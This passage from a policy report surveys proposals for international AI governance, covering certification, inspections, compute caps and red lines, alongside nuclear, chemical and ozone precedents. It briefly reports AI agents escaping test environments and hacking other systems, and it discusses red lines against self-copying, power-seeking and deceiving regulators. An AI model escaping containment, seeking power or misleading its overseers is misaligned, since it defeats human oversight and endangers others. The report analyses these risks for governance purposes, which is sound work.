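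In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose copying this arrangement. An International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. National regulators would deal with the companies, so the leading developers would not have to open their systems to international staff. A country without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf.

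The most original part of Trager and colleagues' proposal is to make enforcement a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading with an uncertified country could lose its own certificate. Sanctions usually fail because each government hopes that others will bear the cost of imposing them. Under this proposal, governments would enforce the rules by default and would have to act together to avoid doing so.

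Bans on a country's AI would put heavy pressure on a medium-sized country that sells software abroad, but much less on the United States, because a government that banned American AI would deprive its own companies of tools they use every day. Japan, by contrast, could turn away Thai aircraft and still have plenty of others. The proposal also excludes AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services, on the grounds that military agreements would take longer and that civilian rules could be a testing ground for them.

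The EU already uses market access as an enforcement tool, though on companies rather than countries. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts research, which would put such testing beyond the Commission's reach.

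These powers over companies are stronger than any that an international body has over AI, and the Commission can use them without the American government's consent. A developer can still escape them by keeping a model out of Europe, and the most dangerous model may be one that a company uses only internally.

### Treaties with inspections

A treaty can provide for inspections without creating an agency. Under START I, the 1991 treaty limiting American and Soviet nuclear weapons, the two sides inspected each other's bases hundreds of times in the first few years (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). A similar AI treaty might let American and Chinese officials visit a short list of each other's data centres. Either government could refuse a visit, but would expect to lose its own access in return.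 *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, leaves open which decisions an AI institution should make and how members should respond to a confirmed breach. Three other proposals answer these questions quite differently.

#### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

Belfield would build up to inspections in five phases. National institutes would test new models, share their methods through the network, and help governments agree on common safeguards at the regular AI summits. A new International AI Agency would then monitor compliance, starting with simple matters such as whether companies had published the safety policies they promised. Trial inspections of data centres would come last and cover only the largest. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might open only a few racks, chosen at random, to check that nobody had tampered with the remote monitoring.

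Belfield expects this to be slow, since the IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to finalize its model inspection agreement. By December 2026, governments had begun the first two phases, but the summits had not produced binding common safeguards.

Trager and colleagues propose an international body that would check governments, while Belfield's agency would check companies and their computing facilities directly. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that complied with the agency's safeguards. The threat of losing access would last because chips go out of date within a few years, so a country cannot stockpile enough to stay at the frontier.

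Belfield thinks the most likely members are the United States and its allies, without China. Leaving China out would make the agency easier to create, but it would have no inspectors in the country most likely to compete with its members. The scheme also assumes that progress will keep depending on ever larger amounts of compute, and Belfield concedes that it would be much less compelling if developers found a way to make progress without them.

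#### Gomes's graduated responses

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that rules on who may release an open-weight model do little to control what happens afterwards, because anyone can download and alter it. Gomes therefore proposes that chips produce signed records of how much computation went into a training run. Developers would also have to show what kind of model they had trained, whether they had completed safety tests and what limits they had declared on its use.

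Routine checks would be largely automatic. Inspectors would look more closely if a developer missed a scheduled report, if its use of computing did not match what it had declared, if someone made a credible complaint, or if a run passed an agreed size. The consequences would then increase by degrees:

- After a first breach, the developer would have to correct the problem and accept more monitoring.
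- If the breach continued, the body would suspend the developer's certification, which would restrict its use of computing infrastructure inside the system.
- For serious or repeated breaches, the body would refer the case to a multilateral enforcement body, and states could respond with export controls.

The scale lets an agency respond to small breaches, for which sanctions would be excessive. Gomes acknowledges that its last stage has the same weakness as the IAEA's, because only states can impose export controls. Gomes also says that checking total training compute in this way is an unsolved research problem. Governments could misuse such controls to shut down rivals or critics, so Gomes would require several parties to authorise any shutdown and would give civil society groups access to the records.

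#### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. Their draft would halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, but the MIRI text is unusually specific. It sets these limits, counted in operations:

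| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval or oversight |
| From 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Declared in advance, approved in writing by American and Chinese inspectors, and limited to listed techniques |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10<sup>23</sup> | Banned |

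The upper limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations is strict. It is a tenth of the 10<sup>25</sup> at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and a third of the roughly 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. After three years at that rate, 10<sup>24</sup> operations would be enough to train a model that would have needed 27 times as many at the start. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train.

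Members would have to keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in declared facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s running at full speed need about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>, so a developer with a hidden cluster just below the limit would need a long time to break the ban.

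An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, review training runs and pause any that looked dangerous. Its Director-General could change the compute limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Either Council member could veto the Technical Body's decisions.

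If a member suspected a secret site, it could ask for a challenge inspection. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year. But the Council would have to approve each one by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The draft partly makes up for this veto by giving the US and Chinese governments everything the Technical Body learns, so their intelligence agencies can reach their own conclusions.

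The penalties escalate from trade restrictions and visa bans to sabotage or military strikes on AI hardware, including in countries that never joined. Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent. Those strikes left the IAEA unable to account for Iran's enriched uranium, so enforcing an AI agreement the same way could mean losing track of the chips it was set up to monitor.

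### Whether the options form one sequence

Governments would not necessarily adopt the eight options in the order the table lists them. For example, the EU can already shut a company out of its market, even though no system of peer review for AI regulators exists. Legal form is a poor guide to authority. FATF can cost a country a good deal of investment despite having no treaty, while the Biological Weapons Convention is a treaty but has no inspectors.

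Some steps depend on others. National regulators must exist before auditors can assess them, and inspectors need an agreed test before they can judge a model. Ho and colleagues describe monitoring that ranges from self-reporting, as in the Paris climate agreement, through checks on national regulators, as at FATF and ICAO, to inspections of large data centres. They expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive. The testing institutes are useful on almost any path because they produce the methods and evidence that later bodies would need.

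The right route also depends on which problem governments are trying to solve. Peer review and certification suit a situation where many countries regulate AI badly and could be pressed to do better, but they do little about two rivals who each suspect the other of secretly racing ahead. Scher and colleagues therefore leave both out of their six-stage plan. American and Chinese leaders would begin with a joint declaration, then exchange confidential information every year about their most important systems and data centres and warn each other of large training runs. They would then test verification methods, and only after that bring a full agreement into force. If the danger lies in that rivalry, spending years building an AI version of FATF might not bring an inspection agreement any closer.

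Several proposed institutions do not belong on a scale of authority at all. Ho and colleagues describe four models, and only their Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. The others are a commission to assess the science, a joint project for safety research and a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would give poorer countries access to advanced systems. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 review by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, sorts 49 proposals into seven models:

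- building scientific consensus
- building political consensus and setting norms
- coordinating policy and regulation
- enforcing standards or restrictions
- stabilisation and emergency response
- joint research
- distributing benefits or access.

A laboratory or a fund has no power over anyone, but it can make the stricter bodies more acceptable by giving governments something to gain from admitting inspectors. Ho and colleagues suggest offering access to the Collaborative's technology only to countries that accept common rules. The bargain behind the IAEA was similar, and Belfield's proposed agency would also combine inspections with help in using the technology.

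### One central body or several

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared a single body with several, drawing on the history of other international regimes. They found that a single body has more political weight and avoids duplicated work. It also helps small countries, which cannot send experts to a dozen forums. Where several bodies cover the same subject, a government or company can choose the most lenient.

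But Cihon, Maas and Kemp argued that a central body tends to be slow to create and hard to change. It also has to choose between strict rules, which keep countries out, and rules that everyone can accept, which are usually weak. Separate bodies can move at different speeds, and one can fail without bringing down the rest. They still thought that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could do good, but that locking in a bad design might be worse than having no central body.

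*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes a single international AI organisation that would begin as a forum for policy debate and acquire regulatory powers as support grew. It argues that the organisation should eventually have binding authority because one country's AI policies have large effects on others. Starting with a forum makes the organisation easier to create, but it does not remove the danger of a bad design. Members used to a body that only hosts discussions may resist giving it inspectors, and its existence gives them a reason not to build another.

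The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that governments will end up with several overlapping institutions, whether or not they intend to. Events since then fit this prediction: the UN has its panel and Dialogue, the testing institutes have their network, the OECD collects companies' reports, and the EU enforces its own law. Even Scher and colleagues, who put everything in one draft text, expect several agreements in practice, because nuclear weapons have separate treaties for the IAEA, non-proliferation and the great powers' arsenals.

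The overlap matters more for some tasks than for others. It is a nuisance when two scientific panels reach different conclusions, though the disagreement may be informative. Two registers of chips or training runs are more dangerous if nobody compares them, because a developer could declare part of its capacity to each and appear to be below the limit in both. Governments could therefore leave research, advice and early warning to several bodies, but they would need one shared set of records for anything they wanted to verify.

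## How international bodies have gained powers step by step

To move from one of these institutions to a stronger one, governments need a legal act, and they can choose from several kinds. Which kind they choose largely determines who can block the move and how long it takes.

### The legal routes

| Route | Whose consent it needs | How fast it can move |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution | A majority of the states voting, or two-thirds on important questions | Weeks to months |
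| New treaty | Each state that joins, often with its parliament's approval | Usually several years |
| Framework convention, then protocols | Each state, separately for the convention and for every protocol | Two or three years for a protocol, once the convention exists |
| Tacit acceptance | States already in the treaty, whose silence counts as consent | Six months to two years |
| Small club that widens | The founders, then each newcomer | Months for the founders, decades for the rest |
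| Referral to the Security Council | Nine of its 15 members, with no veto from the five permanent ones | Days |

The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission on atomic energy, which the Assembly abolished about six years later. Outvoted states cannot block an Assembly resolution, so a resolution is the quickest way to create an office or a panel. But the Assembly cannot make a state admit inspectors.

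An international body normally needs a treaty to gain lasting rights inside a country, and a treaty often takes effect only after a minimum number of countries have ratified it. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect 180 days after the 65th ratification. Under a framework convention, governments accept general duties first, such as sharing research, and negotiate specific limits later in protocols. This brings reluctant states into the talks early, but they can remain in the convention indefinitely without accepting a protocol.

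Under tacit acceptance, states that oppose an amendment must object to it, because silence counts as consent. Governments adopted several sets of amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea, but too few states ratified them for any to take effect. Under the 1974 convention that replaced it, most technical amendments become binding on a set date unless more than a third of the members object, or members with half the world's merchant shipping do. The World Health Organization's health regulations work similarly, except that any state can opt out for itself. The United States opted out of the latest amendments in July 2025, two months before they took effect.

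A small group of countries can act before the rest of the world agrees. In the 1950s the main Western suppliers of nuclear technology tried to agree on safeguards. According to the Rising Powers Initiative, they disagreed for years about how intrusive the system should be before they reached a shared position. The United States later made IAEA safeguards a condition of its nuclear sales outside the European Community. Almost all its customers objected but gave way because they depended on American supplies. The chip agreement that Belfield proposes would rely on the same kind of dependence.

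The Security Council can impose duties on a state without its consent. It has used this power to send in weapons inspectors, most forcefully in Iraq in 1991.

### Nuclear safeguards from 1946 to 1997

Governments first tried to control nuclear energy by creating the strongest institution right away. David Fischer, who helped negotiate the International Atomic Energy Agency's Statute and then worked there for 25 years, recounts the attempt in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. In March 1946 an American committee concluded that inspections would not be enough if each country ran its own nuclear industry. In June Bernard Baruch, the US delegate, therefore proposed an international authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb. It would punish violators, and no country could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its own weapons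 once the authority was working.

The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with states banning nuclear weapons and destroying them within three months before discussing controls. Neither side would take the first risk. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb, and the US Congress banned the sharing of nuclear know-how during the talks. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed inspections of national programmes much like those the NPT introduced two decades later, except that they would have covered both superpowers. The United States and its allies rejected them as inadequate. The talks ended in 1949 after some 200 sessions.

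President Eisenhower's proposal of December 1953 was much more modest. States with nuclear weapons would contribute nuclear material to a common pool for peaceful use, under a new agency. By then the Soviet Union had the bomb, and American companies feared losing reactor sales to the British and Canadians. Eighty-one countries approved the IAEA's Statute in October 1956, and it entered into force the following July. The agency came from a deal that gave most countries access to a technology they wanted.

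The Statute gave inspectors access to all relevant places at all times, but in practice their powers were very limited at first. The agency's first safeguards, in 1959, covered one small research reactor in Japan. Canada had in effect donated the fuel, partly to get the system moving. The first general rules, in 1961, applied only to reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat, and inspectors had to give at least a week's notice. Even these rules met resistance. Fischer (2007), in *Nuclear Safeguards*, recalls that the Soviet Union compared safeguards to a spider's web for trapping developing countries, while India distrusted foreign control of its young nuclear industry. The first inspection took place in Norway in 1962.

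In June 1963 the Soviet Union unexpectedly began to support IAEA safeguards. Its relations with Washington had improved after the Cuban missile crisis, and China, which it had helped towards a bomb, had become hostile. Fischer gives most weight to a third reason, Soviet fear of West Germany's growing nuclear industry. With both superpowers in favour, the IAEA's Board extended the safeguards within five years to reactors of any size and to the plants that make and reprocess fuel.

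These rules still covered individual plants, so a country could accept safeguards on an imported reactor and build another without them. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and governments worried about who would be next. The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, required its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would expose them to industrial espionage, and the treaty would have had little value without the two countries. The 1971 model agreement therefore confined routine inspections to declared material at a few agreed points in each plant. Both had ratified the treaty by 1976.

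#### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq exploited those limits. Its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, had more than 80 buildings besides the two reactors under safeguards. Routine inspectors had no right to enter most of them, and some housed work on a bomb. The rules on how often inspectors visited also helped Iraq. The IAEA assumed that a first weapon would need 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Iraq had more than that in total, but less at each reactor, so inspectors came only twice a year. Iraq later planned to combine the fuel from both reactors in a single bomb. An AI treaty that counted chips in each data centre separately would leave a similar gap.

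The discovery of Iraq's nuclear weapons work depended on a war. After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the Security Council adopted Resolution 687 on 3 April 1991, which required Iraq to accept inspections of its entire nuclear programme. The first inspection began on 15 May. Inspectors could go anywhere without notice, copy documents and take samples. In June Iraqi officials barred inspectors from a site, but the inspectors saw lorries leaving with parts of a machine for enriching uranium. By October they had found three separate enrichment programmes and evidence of work on a bomb design.

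Estimates of how close Iraq had come to building a nuclear bomb varied widely. Rolf Ekeus, who led the UN's parallel inspections of other weapons, thought Iraq might have had enough material for a bomb within 12 to 18 months. Weapon designers from four nuclear powers, who studied captured documents in 1992, reportedly thought the first crude weapon was at least three years away.

The IAEA's Board of Governors tightened safeguards in two parts. By 1995 it had approved measures that existing agreements already allowed, including wider use of environmental samples, and had confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections of undeclared sites. Access to other buildings and related factories needed new legal authority. Several EU countries objected that this would expose trade secrets, might breach their constitutions and would burden only states without nuclear weapons. After 55 meetings,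 a committee agreed on the Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997, six years after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Each state could still decline to adopt it.

Belfield argues that an AI agency could likewise start small and grow. The failure of the Baruch Plan supports starting small, but the IAEA did not grow steadily. Its powers increased when the superpowers agreed, when new countries tested bombs, and when a war exposed a country's cheating. But governments kept the limits set in 1971 after India's first nuclear test in 1974, and revised them only after 1991, when the Board found for the first time that a country had violated its safeguards agreement.

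Fischer found the same pattern in reactor safety, where governments with advanced nuclear industries resisted the agency's involvement until something went wrong. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the United States had strong reservations about international safety agreements. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a convention requiring states to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. It entered into force a month later.

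### Ozone

Governments dealt with damage to the ozone layer much faster. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that blocks harmful sunlight. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its members to cooperate on research but did not require them to cut CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

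The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* followed in September 1987. It required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. In 1990 the members agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. New scientific findings were the main reason for these steps, but substitutes made agreement easier. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had begun to develop alternatives and supported international limits from 1986. The alternatives initially cost more, so a worldwide limit would help create a market for them. Some users, such as electronics makers, later found that doing without CFCs saved money.

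The Montreal Protocol's most useful feature for AI is how its members can tighten it. If they fail to reach consensus, they can adopt an "adjustment" for a chemical already on its lists by a two-thirds vote, provided that majorities of both developing and industrialised countries agree. The adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against it, normally six months after the UN notifies them. Members adopted one set of adjustments on 7 December 1995, and it took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1996). Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each state must ratify. An AI treaty could likewise have a quick procedure for lowering a compute threshold and a slow one for regulating something new.

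However, the ozone agreements' powers to check compliance stayed modest even as their rules became much stricter. They never acquired inspectors, and members report their production and trade each year. A fund set up in 1990 helps developing countries comply, and restrictions on trade with non-members gave other countries a reason to join.

### Chemical weapons

The first bans on chemical weapons had gaps. At the Hague conferences of 1899 and 1907, governments renounced poisoned weapons and projectiles designed to spread suffocating gas. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, in Belgium, and both sides used gas for the rest of the First World War. Gas killed nearly 100,000 people, according to *Chemical Weapons*, an account by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

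Public outrage led to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war. States could still make and store them, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Some later withdrew these reservations, according to a fact sheet from the OPCW, the body that now enforces the chemical weapons ban (OPCW, 2020). The protocol had no inspectors, and by the 1970s and 1980s an estimated 25 states were developing chemical weapons.

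Formal talks on a complete ban on chemical weapons began in 1980 and took 12 years. Iraq's gas attacks in its war with Iran made the talks more urgent, and openDemocracy's *The chemical-weapons ban* calls them the "final spur". In March 1988 Iraqi forces killed around 5,000 people in the Kurdish town of Halabja, according to SSPC, an Indian research group. These attacks might have had little effect on the talks if the Cold War had not been ending. The Soviet Union accepted inspections at short notice in 1987, after resisting them for years. Chemical companies helped negotiators design procedures that would protect their trade secrets.

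States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993. While they ratified it, a preparatory commission wrote detailed procedures and set up the future Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), so inspections could begin in 1997, when the convention entered into force. By July 2023 the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared.

### Why the biological talks failed

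Biological weapons had a similar history until the last step. In the late 1960s Britain, hoping for a quicker agreement, suggested dealing with them separately, and states signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. President Nixon had already ended the American programme, so the United States gave up little by joining the ban.

In 1992 Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had run a secret biological weapons programme in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol to add the missing verification, with compulsory declarations and visits to laboratories. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose defence research and drug companies' secrets. The other members would not go ahead without it. That autumn, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, but the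 government still opposed the draft. In December it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate.

Both a discovery and an attack prompted the biological talks, much as they had the nuclear and chemical ones, so such shocks are not sufficient. The biological talks lacked the leading power's support, and the drug industry was much warier of inspections than chemical companies had been.

### How long each step took

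| Step | Proposal or start of talks | Signature or approval | Entry into force | First inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol | May 1925 | June 1925 | February 1928 | No inspectors |
| Baruch Plan | June 1946 | Never | Never | Never |
| IAEA Statute | December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | 1962 |
| NPT and comprehensive safeguards | 1958 | July 1968 | March 1970 | From 1972 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1968 | April 1972 | March 1975 | No inspectors |
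| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 1997 |
| Vienna Convention on ozone | 1981 | March 1985 | September 1988 | No inspectors |
| Montreal Protocol | March 1985 | September 1987 | January 1989 | No inspectors |
| Nuclear accident notification | May 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 | No inspectors |
| Resolution 687 on Iraq | Early 1991 | April 1991 | April 1991 | May 1991 |
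| Additional Protocol | 1993 | May 1997 | State by state, from late 1997 | Varies by state |
| Biological verification protocol | 1995 | Never | Never | Never |

The IAEA carried out its first inspection eight or nine years after Eisenhower's speech, and the OPCW carried out its first 17 years after talks began. If governments proposed an AI agency in December 2026 and built it at the IAEA's pace, its inspectors would start work in about 2035. The quick agreements required much less of states. The accident convention, for example, obliges a state to share information after an emergency, but not to let anyone in.

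Iraq is the exception. Inspectors arrived within six weeks with almost unlimited rights, because Iraq had just lost a war and the IAEA already had trained staff and laboratories. No government could expect to impose such terms on the United States or China. States could still shorten the delay after a treaty enters into force by recruiting inspectors and testing methods while they negotiate, as the chemical weapons commission did while it waited for ratifications.

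### Automatic and discretionary escalation

Most of these steps were discretionary, meaning that governments looked at the evidence and decided each time whether to act. Escalation is automatic when a rule agreed in advance brings in a stronger measure without another decision. The return of sanctions on Iran in 2025 was close to automatic. Under the Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal, any country still in the deal could report a serious breach. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, and a permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany gave notice in August 2025, and Russia and China could not veto the sanctions' return.

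An automatic duty achieves little if states face no consequences for ignoring it. The NPT required North Korea, which joined in December 1985, to bring a safeguards agreement into force within 18 months. North Korea did so in April 1992, nearly five years late, and the treaty prescribed no penalty for the delay.

The ozone regime combines scheduled reviews with discretionary decisions. Experts assess the science for member governments at least every four years. Under the wording reproduced in the Attorney General's Chambers' *Revised Laws of Saint Lucia* (2023), the governments then "may decide" whether to make adjustments, but they are not required to act on the evidence.

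AI governance has some early versions of both discretionary and automatic triggers. The UN advisers suggested that governments reconsider an agency if risks grow, which leaves the decision entirely to governments. The EU's AI Act is closer to automatic, because a model trained with enough compute faces extra duties unless its developer can rebut the presumption that it is risky. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that the European Commission can update this threshold without full parliamentary approval. They suggest revising such thresholds whenever a new model matches the previous best performance with less compute.

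An automatic rule prevents governments from stalling once the evidence arrives. But a government that knows it will be bound has reason to insist on a vague or very high trigger, or to refuse to sign. A number chosen in advance may also turn out to measure the wrong thing. The approach used for Iran is a reasonable compromise, in which the measure takes effect unless governments act together to stop it.

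### How powers shrink again

Institutions can also lose powers, sometimes on a date fixed in advance. The NPT had an initial term of 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they made it permanent, and the safeguards agreements became permanent with it. A state can still leave the treaty with three months' notice.

A sunset clause ends a power unless someone renews it. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN and OPCW team to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria, and later renewed it for a year. The team attributed responsibility for six attacks. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed further extensions, and the team closed in November 2017. The power returned in June 2018 because the OPCW's members, none of whom holds a veto, could vote to give the organisation's own staff the same task. UNODA records that the new investigators issued reports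 in 2020, 2021 and 2023.

Whether a mandate continues or lapses by default matters as much as when it comes up for review. If the Syrian team's mandate had continued until the Security Council voted to end it, a veto could have protected it. Governments wary of giving an AI agency permanent powers could ask for regular reviews instead of an expiry date, so that a single opponent could not end inspections by blocking their renewal.

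Governments can also weaken an institution without changing its mandate. In the 1990s the IAEA's member states held its budget to zero growth while adding to its safeguards work. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its reactors in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two new power plants. The deal also postponed full inspections until much of the construction was complete, which Fischer expected to take at least five years. The agency kept its legal right to inspect two suspected waste sites but could not exercise it during that time.

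## Severity as a condition: which dangers and incidents would count

Governments strengthened international controls after Iraq's hidden programme, the Chernobyl disaster and the gas attack on Halabja had left little doubt that the danger was serious. For AI, the UN's advisers made seriousness a condition in advance but did not say how to measure it. Two years later, on 16 September 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres was still calling for a shared understanding of when more powerful systems would need stronger safeguards. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats.

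### The parts of severity

Severity depends on how much harm a danger could do, how likely it is and whether the damage could be repaired. A danger can be high on one of these measures and low on another. Suppose one danger has a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss. The average loss is $1 billion a year in both cases, but the two dangers require different institutions. The smaller disaster happens about once a decade, so regulators can study each case and improve the rules, and a body that collects incident reports would help them. Regulators will probably have no data on the larger one until it happens, and recovery may then be impossible. To prevent it, someone has to verify precautions in advance.

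Experts disagree most about probability. If an expert put the yearly chance of the larger disaster at 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, the average loss would rise to $100 billion a year. No past record could show which estimate was right.

Whether harm crosses borders decides if an international body has a part to play at all. Imagine that a safety rule would cost a country $2 billion and prevent $10 billion of expected harm, of which $1 billion would fall at home and $9 billion abroad. The world as a whole would gain $8 billion from the rule, but the country itself would lose $1 billion, so its government has a reason not to adopt it. Other governments cannot pass the rule on its behalf. If all the harm fell at home, the government would already have good reason to act, and foreign inspectors would add little, however terrible the harm was. (The UN's advisers would also have an agency watch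 for grave breaches of human rights, which can happen inside one country, so they did not limit its work to cross-border harm.)

A country can sometimes block harm that comes from abroad. For example, a government can ban a foreign chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, as the EU now has the power to do. But a ban won't stop a hacking attack launched from another country, an engineered disease or a stolen copy of a model. Each country depends on other countries to take precautions against these dangers, so the argument for an international power is strongest for them.

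### The thresholds proposed so far

In paragraph 207 of its report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI suggested three possible thresholds for moving to a stronger institution:

- the prospect that someone will develop uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a human, a company or a state
- signs of "superintelligence", which the members said was not present in the systems of 2024.

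The threshold about uncontrollable systems would apply earliest, because it requires only the prospect of such systems, but the Advisory Body did not say who should judge that prospect. "Uncontainable" is also ambiguous. It could describe a system that breaks out of its developer's computers, or any open-weight model, since a developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

The threshold for untraceable systems applies only after deployment, and it depends on the skill of the investigators. Police who cannot trace an AI agent in a week may be able to trace it in a month. Superintelligence has no agreed test, and a model can outperform every expert in one field while failing at ordinary work in another.

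The list does not cover people who use an obedient AI system to build a weapon or attack a power grid. The Advisory Body did not present the list as complete, but many companies' own thresholds are about this kind of misuse.

The Advisory Body's report also describes a more graded precedent. In 1975 biologists agreed on limits for gene-splicing experiments. They required stricter containment for experiments they thought riskier, and essentially prohibited certain high-risk experiments for which nobody could guarantee containment. This approach does not require defining a single point at which a danger becomes serious.

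#### If-then commitments

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes much more specific triggers. A company or regulator commits in advance that if a model has a particular capability, its release or development will wait until particular protections are in place. Karnofsky calls the capability a "tripwire". In his main example, the tripwire is the ability to advise an amateur well enough to give them a substantial chance (perhaps more than 10%) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The amateur might have a college education, $50,000 and six months. The developer of such a model would have to make sure that determined users could not get this advice from it and that terrorists were very unlikely to steal it.

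People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can support the same commitment, because those who expect danger soon can expect protections soon, and sceptics can expect to pay for little more than testing. Because the tests are imperfect, Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer, so that the protections apply when a model appears to be nearing the tripwire.

Karnofsky accepts that testers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely, and that the method suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. He also expects voluntary commitments to fail under commercial pressure unless governments back them with regulation, and probably with international coordination. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies whose policies he discusses.

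In these commitments, the "then" is something a company does. Governments could write similar rules for institutions. For example, they might agree to make incident reporting compulsory in every member state once two national testing institutes find that a model has passed a certain test.

#### Red lines

A red line is an outright prohibition. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China and the West. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), agreed in Beijing, proposes that no AI system should:

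- be capable of making or upgrading copies of itself unless people have expressly agreed to this and taken part
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

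The scientists wanted governments to register large models and training runs immediately. They also wanted access to world markets to depend on an international audit of each country's rules, much as Trager and colleagues propose. At a later meeting in Venice, they called for national AI safety authorities to make emergency preparedness agreements with each other (*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, 2024).

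Civil society groups launched a wider campaign at the UN on 22 September 2025. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people support it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. It gives examples of possible red lines but endorses none, leaving scientists and diplomats to define them. This made it easier to sign but postponed the hardest part of the work. On 5 December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, governments still had no such agreement.

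Some red lines are much easier to define than others. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, contrasts self-copying, which involves identifiable actions, with "power-seeking". Power-seeking is harder to define because even an agent that asks for more computing power to finish a harmless task is in some sense increasing its power. The article suggests describing one clearly acceptable case and one clearly unacceptable case, then using further examples to narrow the gap between them.

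The article would also require developers to prove in advance that their systems will not cross the lines, though it acknowledges that developers of many current language models probably cannot do so. Applied strictly, that rule could keep a large share of today's models off the market, so governments seem unlikely to agree to it soon.

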